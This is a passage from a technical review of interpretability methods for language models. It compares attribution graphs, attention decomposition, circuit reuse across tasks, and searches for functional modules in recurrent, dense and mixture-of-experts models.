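$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\!\left(W^{\ell}_{\text{enc}}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The vector *a*<sup>ℓ</sup> lists how active each feature at layer ℓ is, and *ŷ*<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared error of the predictions and penalises active features. Writing to many layers lets one feature replace a chain of features that repeat and amplify the same signal.

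To explain one output token on one prompt, an analyst builds an attribution graph:

1. Run the model and record which features are active at each position.
2. Add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction differs from the real MLP output.
3. Freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from this run.
4. Calculate the edges between active features.
5. Prune the graph, then group features with similar roles by hand.
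6. Change some of the features in the original model and check whether later features and the output respond as the graph predicts.

Freezing makes all direct connections between features linear. If source feature *s* has activation *a<sub>s</sub>*, its edge to target *t* and the target's total input are

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

The weight *w*<sub>*s*→*t*</sub> is the sum over all paths from *s* to *t* through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. Suppose one feature with activation 2 and weight 1.5 contributes 3, another contributes −1 and an error term contributes 0.5. The target's input is then 2.5, and the graph accounts for all of it except the 0.5 from the error term, whose origin is unknown.

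Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete "36+59=". One path in the graph handled the last digits, and another handled the approximate size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The interventions are therefore better evidence for two separate paths than for any exact rule for the digits.

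### What the graph leaves out

With the error terms and frozen values in place, the substitute model matches the original exactly on the chosen prompt. This match holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the features are right. A harder test is to replace the MLPs throughout and add no error terms. In an 18-layer research model, the substitute with the largest transcoder then gave the same top token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on easier text.

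| | 18-layer model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 10 million | 30 million |
| Active features per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | 11.5% | 21.7% |

Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of a graph's nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by about a fifth. Ameisen and colleagues also draw simplified diagrams from these graphs, but they do not test whether the diagrams are sufficient, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features.

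The evidence on whether the edges match the original model is mixed. Across 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. Disturbances had similar effects in the two models one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over further layers. Short stretches of a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones. On a request for malicious code with scrambled spelling and capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, which hid nearly all of the computation there. The graph also omits features that are inactive because another feature suppressed them.

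Feature graphs can pass a test of necessity but fail a strict test of sufficiency. *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* uses sparse autoencoders to identify a path of features that are active inside brackets. Ablating that path cut the probability of a closing bracket from 42 per cent to almost zero. But ablating every feature outside a graph made the output meaningless.

### Explaining attention

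The frozen attention patterns are a more basic limitation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) states that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but omit any effect a feature has on where the model attends. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate this with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the output "Sally", but it omits the central step in induction, in which the model attends to the earlier "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it.

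Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. If *f<sub>a</sub>*(*i*) is the activation of feature *a* at position *i* and *d<sub>a</sub>* is its direction, the attention score splits into pairs:

$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^\top W_{QK}\, d_b$$

For an ordinary induction head, the largest term should pair "the current token is X" in the query with "the previous token was X" in the key. A later post in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the method to a head that helps with rhyme and attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". The query side contains a feature for an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, so the head matches sounds instead of identical tokens.

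The number of pairs is the main difficulty. A hundred active features at each of two positions give 10,000 terms for every head. Researchers have tried several ways to reduce this complexity:

- *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds a few subspaces of a head's queries and keys that stand for known properties, and reports how much of the score they leave unexplained.
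- Multitoken transcoders replace an attention layer with learned features, each of which has its own mixture of the heads' attention patterns. They can therefore represent an operation that several heads share.
- *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that it attends to fewer tokens. In ten graphs for GPT-2, 90 per cent of the attribution then came from 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads.

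The last approach explains the retrained model, and the original may have worked differently.

Grouping the features also used to require a person. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed. *ADAG* (2026) automates both the grouping and the descriptions. It uses ordinary MLP neurons, so it doesn't require training a transcoder. Its groups come from each prompt's graph, so they are not yet blocks of the whole model.

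### The methods side by side

| | Partition into blocks | Circuit of heads | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | Every head or MLP, or smaller pieces | The heads that matter for one task | Active features at each position, and error terms |
| Behaviour chosen first? | No, but testing a block requires one | Yes | Yes, as a prompt and an output token |
| Where it holds | The whole model, if roles are stable | One family of prompts | One prompt |
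| Left unexplained | What the blocks compute, and which channels real text uses | MLPs, if left intact, and backups that the search missed | Causes of attention, reconstruction errors and inactive features |
| Main cost | Ablations for each proposed block | About one run per edge with ACDC | Training the transcoder |

Learned subcomponents of the weights fall between the columns, because one set covers the whole model but different ones matter at each token.

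Partitioning a model takes far less computing time than circuit analysis. Mapping the couplings in Pythia-6.9B took minutes on a consumer graphics card. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on an H100, a graphics processor for data centres, takes about 210 hours for the 2-billion-weight Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-weight version. After that, each graph needs roughly one backward pass per active feature. However, these figures leave out some of the work that partitioning requires, because the map only gives candidate blocks and someone still has to find out what they do.

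### Three descriptions of induction

Each method gives a different account of how a model continues a repeated sequence.

| Description | What it explains | Evidence | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads in sequence | How the model finds the token to copy | Simple rules can largely replace the heads' attention | Other heads that do the same job |
| A community of 30 heads | Which heads GPT-2 small needs for copying | Removal destroys 94.7% of the gain from repetition | What each head contributes |
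| Two stream directions | Where in the stream copying is vulnerable | Deletion destroys 92.3% of the gain in GPT-2 small | Which heads write and read the signal |

The evidence for the first row comes from a comment by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). His team studied two-layer models without MLPs. They replaced a head with one that follows a fixed attention rule, and measured how much this reversed the rise in loss caused by ablating the original head. For the previous-token head, always attending to the previous token recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to exact matches recovered about 65 per cent, and allowing for longer matches recovered another 10 percentage points. This experiment tests the explanation of what each head does, whereas the evidence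 for the other two rows shows only whether the model needs certain parts.

The two-head account describes the mechanism correctly but understates how many heads take part. In the small network that *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) examines, removing any one second-layer head other than the strongest barely changed accuracy. Even without the strongest head, the others together reached about 98 per cent accuracy. Switching off all but one second-layer head at a time gave a better measure of each head's contribution. Wang's community in GPT-2 small includes redundant heads of this kind, which a search for the strongest induction heads would miss.

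### Whether circuits share parts

If every task had its own circuit, a collection of circuits would be as complicated as the model and would not divide it into a small number of blocks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 medium. One is name completion. The other lists objects with their colours, such as a blue pencil and a black necklace, and asks for the colour of one of them.

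The circuits for name completion and the colour task contain 32 distinct heads, and 25 of these (78 per cent) are in both. The model has 384 heads, so two random sets of the same sizes would share about two. The four heads found only in the name completion circuit are three inhibition heads and a suppressing head. The three found only in the colour circuit collect the content of the question and direct the mover heads' attention.

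An intervention supports the idea that the shared part works the same way in both tasks. The model answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads so that this part of the circuit behaved as it does in name completion, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent and the mover heads responded as expected from the name-completion circuit.

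Other comparisons found less overlap. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a number greater than an earlier one shares almost nothing with the circuit for name completion. Merullo and colleagues also caution that they have no exact method for quantifying overlap. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) studied a model trained on operations such as reversing or shifting a string. It divides the number of nodes two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them. Most pairs scored between 0.20 and 0.30, and the circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting scored 0.36 to 0.42. These scores are hard to judge without the circuits' sizes, since two random circuits that each contain 40 per cent of the nodes would score about 0.25. The three circuits with high overlap also did worse than others when applied to one another's tasks, so shared nodes do not guarantee a shared function.

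Reuse may also be limited to the last steps. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports partial reuse between two tasks but notes that both require a yes-or-no answer, so the shared heads might process only the answer. It concludes that one should presume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting.

A partition puts each head in exactly one block, so heads shared between circuits are hard to assign. One solution is to group heads by the set of tasks they serve. For the two tasks in GPT-2 medium, this would give a group of 25 heads that serve both tasks, groups of four and three that each serve one, and 352 heads that serve neither. But the inhibition heads would be left out of the shared group only because the model uses them badly on the colour task. Such groups depend on which tasks the analyst chose and how well the model performs them.

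### When to use each, and when to use both

Circuit analysis is better for studying a particular behaviour. At its best, it finds a step-by-step mechanism that predicts the model's mistakes on new prompts, as it did for sentences with two repeated names. An attribution graph works well for explaining a single puzzling output, unless the interesting step happens in the attention.

A partition is more useful than circuit analysis when the analyst does not yet know which behaviours to study. It covers components that no chosen task would have exposed, and it can show that a well-known mechanism involves many more components than its circuit includes. But its blocks have no meaning until someone finds a task that depends on them.

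Analysts can use circuits to test a division into blocks, and blocks to test a circuit. An analyst with several known circuits can count how many of their edges stay inside a block and compare the count with that for random groupings that have the same number of heads per layer. If circuits for different tasks cross from one block to another along the same directions, those directions are probably a real channel. Blocks can also help an analyst check whether a circuit is complete. If a block contains a circuit's main heads, its other members are natural candidates for missing backups, and ablating them together with the main heads would test whether they are.

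Ameisen and colleagues have already combined weights with activity at the level of features. They multiplied features' write and read vectors to get connections that hold for every prompt, much like the couplings between components. Many of the strongest connections linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. They therefore rescaled each connection *V<sub>ij</sub>* from feature *i* to feature *j*:

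$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

After the correction, many more of the top connections made sense for the features examined. But the formula also removes the connection between a feature and any feature it reliably suppresses, because the two are never active at the same time. An analyst who used it to draw edges for a partition would need to search for suppression separately.

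## Comparison with functional modules

A partition groups the parts of a model by which other parts they exchange information with, whereas researchers looking for functional modules group them by what they do. A module supports one function, such as grammar or arithmetic, and an analyst can damage it without damaging the other modules. These researchers study whether the whole network consists of such modules.

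To find a partition, the analyst measures the coupling *s*(*u*, *v*) between every two parts. To find modules, the analyst measures the damage *D*(*u*, *t*) that ablating part *u* does to task *t*, then groups parts whose ablation damages the same tasks. Two heads can therefore be in the same module without ever exchanging a signal, or in different modules despite constantly exchanging signals.

### Double dissociation

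The standard evidence for modules in neuroscience is a double dissociation, in which damage to part A impairs only function A and damage to part B impairs only function B. Both halves of this pattern are needed. Suppose ablating part A lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points on arithmetic and by 5 on grammar. Arithmetic might simply be more fragile, so that any damage would impair it more. But if ablating part B lowers accuracy by 30 points on grammar and by only 4 on arithmetic, fragility cannot explain both results.

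Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, turn this pattern into a score:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(\Delta_{AA}, \Delta_{BB}) - \max(\Delta_{AB}, \Delta_{BA})\big)$$

Here Δ<sub>*AB*</sub> is the drop in accuracy on task B after the analyst ablates part A. In the example, the score is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. A score cannot exceed the intact network's accuracy minus the accuracy of guessing, so scores for different tasks are not directly comparable.

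### Modules as neurons and as subspaces

A network can have modules even if none of its neurons is specialised. Suppose function A depends on the sum of two neurons' activations and function B depends on their difference. Ablating either neuron harms both functions. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees makes the sum and the difference separate coordinates, so an analyst can delete one and leave the other intact. If the two functions depend on directions that are not at right angles, no rotation separates them, but a more general linear map can.

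Saha and colleagues therefore multiply the network's activation vector *h* by a matrix *Q* and divide the result into three parts, one for each function and one for everything else:

$$Qh = [\,z_A,\; z_B,\; z_{\text{rest}}\,]$$

They define three levels of modularity by what *Q* may do:

- For modules made of neurons, *Q* only reorders the coordinates.
- For modules that appear after a rotation, *Q* is orthogonal, so it preserves all lengths and angles.
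- For modules that appear after a general linear map, *Q* is any invertible matrix, with a limit on how unevenly it stretches the space.

Saha and colleagues ran their causal tests on recurrent networks, which update a single state vector step by step. Each network had 256 units and learned eleven simple tasks. The main comparison is between two tasks that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They trained *Q* so that a simple readout could solve one task from *z<sub>A</sub>* and the other from *z<sub>B</sub>*. They then set one subspace to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on new trials.

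| Activation function | Neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

Earlier research found that few neurons in tanh networks specialise in one task, and concluded that these networks lack modules. The scores suggest that the modules exist but do not align with neurons. A learned search for better sets of neurons raised the tanh score only to 0.08.

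The controls suggest that a flexible map cannot find modules in every network. The best score with a linear map was 0.05 for pairs of tasks that share a computation. In ten other networks, which judged either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average. Random maps that stretched the space just as unevenly scored 0.001, and maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01.

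The modules in these ten networks were still not self-contained. Ablating the motion subspace lowered accuracy on motion from 87 to 51 per cent, about chance, and accuracy on colour only to 84 per cent. But ablating everything outside the motion and colour subspaces lowered accuracy on both tasks to about 72 per cent, so both tasks also depended on shared information.

### Syntax and meaning in language models

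The evidence for language models is weaker. Saha and colleagues averaged the vectors in the second-to-last layer over all tokens of a sentence. They trained one subspace to place paraphrases close together and another to place sentences with the same grammatical structure close together. They then checked which sentences were nearest neighbours in each subspace. The selectivity score is

$$S = \frac{\text{accuracy in the intended subspace} - \text{accuracy in the other}}{\text{accuracy in the intended subspace}}$$

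For GPT-2 XL, counting only the nearest neighbour, the scores were:

| Property | Neurons | After a rotation | After a general linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Two Pythia models gave broadly similar results. The abstract describes this as a dissociation under ablation, but Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in recurrent networks, and the appendix reports no ablations in language models. Retrieval shows that an analyst can separate the two kinds of information, but not that the model would use one just as well if the other were deleted. Saha and colleagues name behavioural tests as a next step.

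The neuron-level result is also less informative here than in a recurrent network. If the averaged vectors come from the residual stream, their coordinate axes are arbitrary, so failing to find modules among the coordinates is not evidence about MLP neurons. Unlike a recurrent network's state, the stream does no processing of its own, so separate subspaces for syntax and meaning could be two channels between components that process both.

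### Earlier searches for modules

Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, had already removed parts of a language model. They trained networks on tasks that combine two rules. In one task, three of four images show a shape that is both inside another shape and touching it, and the network must pick the fourth. They then froze the weights θ and trained a mask *m* of zeros and ones so that the subnetwork θ ⊙ *m* applied only one of the rules.

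Each subnetwork was tested in two ways. On its own, it should do better on examples that depend on its rule than on examples that depend on the other rule. When it is removed from the full network, the remainder should do worse on examples that depend on the removed subnetwork's rule than on examples that depend on the other. The removal test matters because training a mask can produce a function that the full network never used.

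Lepori and colleagues ran these tests on three image models and on the language model BERT-Small, which had to detect sentences with mismatched subjects and verbs. Many of the models had modular subnetworks, though most did not separate the rules perfectly, and pretraining made the structure of the language models more consistent. They trained the image models without dropout, a technique that randomly disables units, because dropout makes networks more robust to having parts removed. Their results may therefore overstate how easily an analyst could separate parts of an ordinary model.

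*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 project from a training programme for alignment researchers, had less success. It looked for modules in two of Meta's OPT models, with 125 million and 2.7 billion weights. It rejected graph modularity because attention has no obvious representation as a fixed graph. It then computed the singular values of the Jacobian to look for a narrow point where modules might pass on short summaries. In the model as a whole, the residual connections hide any such point by copying the input straight to the output. Single attention layers showed no clear one either.

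The last attempt compared activations on ten texts, a mix of news articles, machine learning papers and code. Texts of the same kind often produced similar activations, except for the news articles. The project found no strong evidence for or against modules. Similar activations would not have settled the question, because two texts can activate the same components for reasons unrelated to a module. The project also proposed a demanding test, which is to remove everything except a supposed code module and see whether the model continues Shakespeare with code.

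### Modules in larger language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the causal evidence that these searches lacked. Han, Andreas and colleagues studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

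Each task consists of pairs of problems that differ in one detail, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate each neuron's importance from the difference in its activation between the two problems. They kept the most important 0.1 per cent of MLP neurons for each task. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 per cent for tasks from different domains. Clustering the tasks by overlap largely recovered the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78.

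They then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with values from the altered problems and tested the model on every other task.

| Source of the ablated neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

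Han and colleagues report average damage of 25.9 per cent within domains and 2.5 per cent across them. Formal reasoning accounts for 20 of the 46 tasks and 380 of the 580 within-domain pairs, which raises the within-domain average. Giving each domain equal weight reduces it to 19.1 per cent, still about eight times the damage across domains. Replacing activations with averages or zeros gave similar results. These results are strong evidence for specialised neurons, though the evidence is least convincing for social reasoning.

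It is weaker evidence that the domains use separate machinery throughout. A neuron that responds identically to "86 + 15" and "86 + 16" gets no score, even if every arithmetic task needs it. The method therefore finds neurons that help distinguish one answer from another and can miss those that several domains share. It also leaves out attention heads.

GPT-2, which could not solve the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the finer modules reflect computation and not just vocabulary, since GPT-2 also represents the meanings of physical and social words. They suggest that specialisation reduces interference while the model processes text and while it learns.

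### Specialisation of experts

The experts in a mixture-of-experts model seem to be ready-made modules, because a router sends each token to only a few of them in each layer. The question is whether an expert, or a group of experts, supports one function.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts have narrow jobs, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and do not cover whole fields such as biology. They also tested how well a classifier could detect 58 concepts from only a few neurons. A classifier that used a single neuron usually did better when the neuron came from an expert than when it came from an ordinary MLP, especially in models that use a small fraction of their experts at a time. Part of this advantage may come from the test itself, because for each expert they used only tokens that the router had sent to it, so the router had already partly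 sorted them.

Narrow experts could still form broader modules together. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested this on Command A+, which has 218 billion weights and 128 experts per layer. Before removing any experts, they used routing patterns to choose six families of 16, three for languages and three for abilities. A family counted as a module if removing it hurt performance on its own kind of text more than removing random experts did, and at least three times as much as it hurt performance on any related kind.

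| Family | Rise in loss on its own text (nats) | Largest rise on related text | Upper range for random experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| General knowledge | 0.10 | not given | 0.19 |

Only Arabic passed when Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. Other results depended on the measure used. Removing the mathematics family looked selective when they measured the likelihood of correct solutions, but in accuracy tests it harmed general reasoning almost as much as it harmed mathematics. Those tests were small, with 25 mathematics problems.

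The rule is stricter than a double dissociation. Removing the Spanish family harmed Spanish far more than Arabic, and removing the Arabic family did the reverse, but the Spanish family still failed because removing it raised the loss on Arabic by 0.43 nats. Removing 16 random experts could raise that loss by as much as 0.64 nats. Performance on Arabic may be sensitive to losing experts in general, in which case we can learn little from the 0.43-nat increase about what the Spanish experts do.

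The choice of families may also have hidden some modules. Salomone and colleagues seem to have masked the same expert numbers in every layer, but experts with the same number in different layers have separate weights and no built-in reason to share a function. Their result is good evidence against these six families, except Arabic, but not against every grouping. It agrees with the failure of Xu's community of heads in OLMoE, where a pattern in the model's activity also did not predict what its performance depended on.

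Smaller targets give mixed results too. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looks for the experts behind single facts. Switching off the selected experts removed the answer more often than switching off random ones, but it often failed, especially when the model knew the answer in most languages. Ternovtsii (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, used much simpler experts that each write along a single direction. Suppressing one geographic expert lowered the probability of geographic words by 23 per cent, so most of the function survived even with these simpler experts.

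### Models built to be separable

Researchers can constrain a model so that its parts are separate from the start, instead of searching for parts in a finished model. In *The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026), the residual stream is the sum of two streams. Only attention writes to the token stream, which starts as the token embeddings, and only MLPs write to the context stream, which starts at zero. Attention heads copy content only from the token stream.

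Kerce and Fox also divide the stream into one slice per head and limit how the slices mix. In the version they recommend, the slice *y<sub>k</sub>* that head *k* receives is

$$y_k = \sum_h W_{kh}\, x_h$$

where *x<sub>h</sub>* is the slice that belongs to head *h* and *W<sub>kh</sub>* is a single number. With six heads, a 6 × 6 table describes how content passes between them at this step.

| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
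|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| One number per pair of heads in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLPs | 2.62 | 7.9% |

These increases in loss are smaller than they would be relative to an ordinary transformer, because the unrestricted model used as the baseline already has two streams. In a separate comparison, splitting the stream raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67, so the recommended version's loss is probably about 6 per cent higher than an ordinary transformer's.

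An analyst can read this model's connection strengths directly, whereas GPT-2's have to be estimated with coupling coefficients. In the trained model's tables, one head receives from and sends to many others, and the strongest connections are in the last layers. Removing all mixing in attention also made heads more specialised. In 48 per cent of cases, one head attended to the word that a pronoun or description referred to, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for heads in the unrestricted model.

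The tables cover only the content that heads copy. Queries and keys are still computed from both streams through unrestricted matrices, so the tables would not show a signal that changes where a head attends, such as the inhibition signal in GPT-2 small. The streams also do not show a double dissociation. Deleting the token stream raised the loss by 36 per cent and deleting the context stream raised it by 9.5 per cent, but both figures measure general prediction, not two different functions. The models have fewer than 30 million weights and were trained on school texts, so the performance penalty at larger scales is unknown.

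Training a weight-sparse transformer instead forces most of its weights to zero, so each component can read from and write to only a few others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. Ablating the few nodes in these circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks, so the circuits are necessary as well as sufficient.

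This comparison holds the loss equal, so it does not show how much the constraint reduces performance at a given model size or amount of training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports only that the models retain some ability to model language. It also finds that many of their remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. The 2025 paper trains a sparse model together with linear maps between its activations and those of an existing dense model, which may offer a way to apply such findings to ordinary models. However, a small circuit is not necessarily a module, because circuits for different tasks can share nodes.

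### When the two groupings agree

Grouping a model's parts by communication produces the same blocks as grouping them by function when each function has its own parts and those parts communicate mainly with one another. He and Wu's purpose-built four-module model nearly meets this condition, although answering some of its questions requires two blocks and the channel between them.

In other cases the groupings differ:

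| Situation | Grouping by communication | Grouping by function |
|---|---|---|
| Several heads in one layer do the same job | May separate them, since they cannot feed one another | Puts them together |
| An early stage prepares the input for many tasks | May put it with whichever later parts read it most | Makes it a shared part, whose loss harms every task |
| Two specialised parts exchange information constantly | Merges them | Keeps them apart |
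| One head serves two functions along different directions | Needs units smaller than heads | Needs subspaces instead of heads |

The first row may describe much of what Han and colleagues found. The neurons they identified for the three kinds of reasoning are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so a domain could have many specialised neurons but few direct connections among them. The second row fits the 25 heads in GPT-2 medium that are used for both name completion and the colour task.

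Wang's induction community in GPT-2 small may be both a local block and a functional module, because its heads were grouped by their connections and removing them destroyed one ability. Wang tested no other community, so this is only half of a double dissociation.

None of these studies divides one model in both ways. An analyst could do so with the models Han and colleagues used, whose weights are public. The analyst would compute the coupling coefficient for each pair of neurons in different layers, then compare pairs from the same domain with pairs from different domains at the same depths. Stronger coupling within domains would mean that the functional modules are also communication blocks. If there were no difference, the neurons might still communicate through attention heads, so the analyst would have to include those paths before concluding that the two groupings differ.
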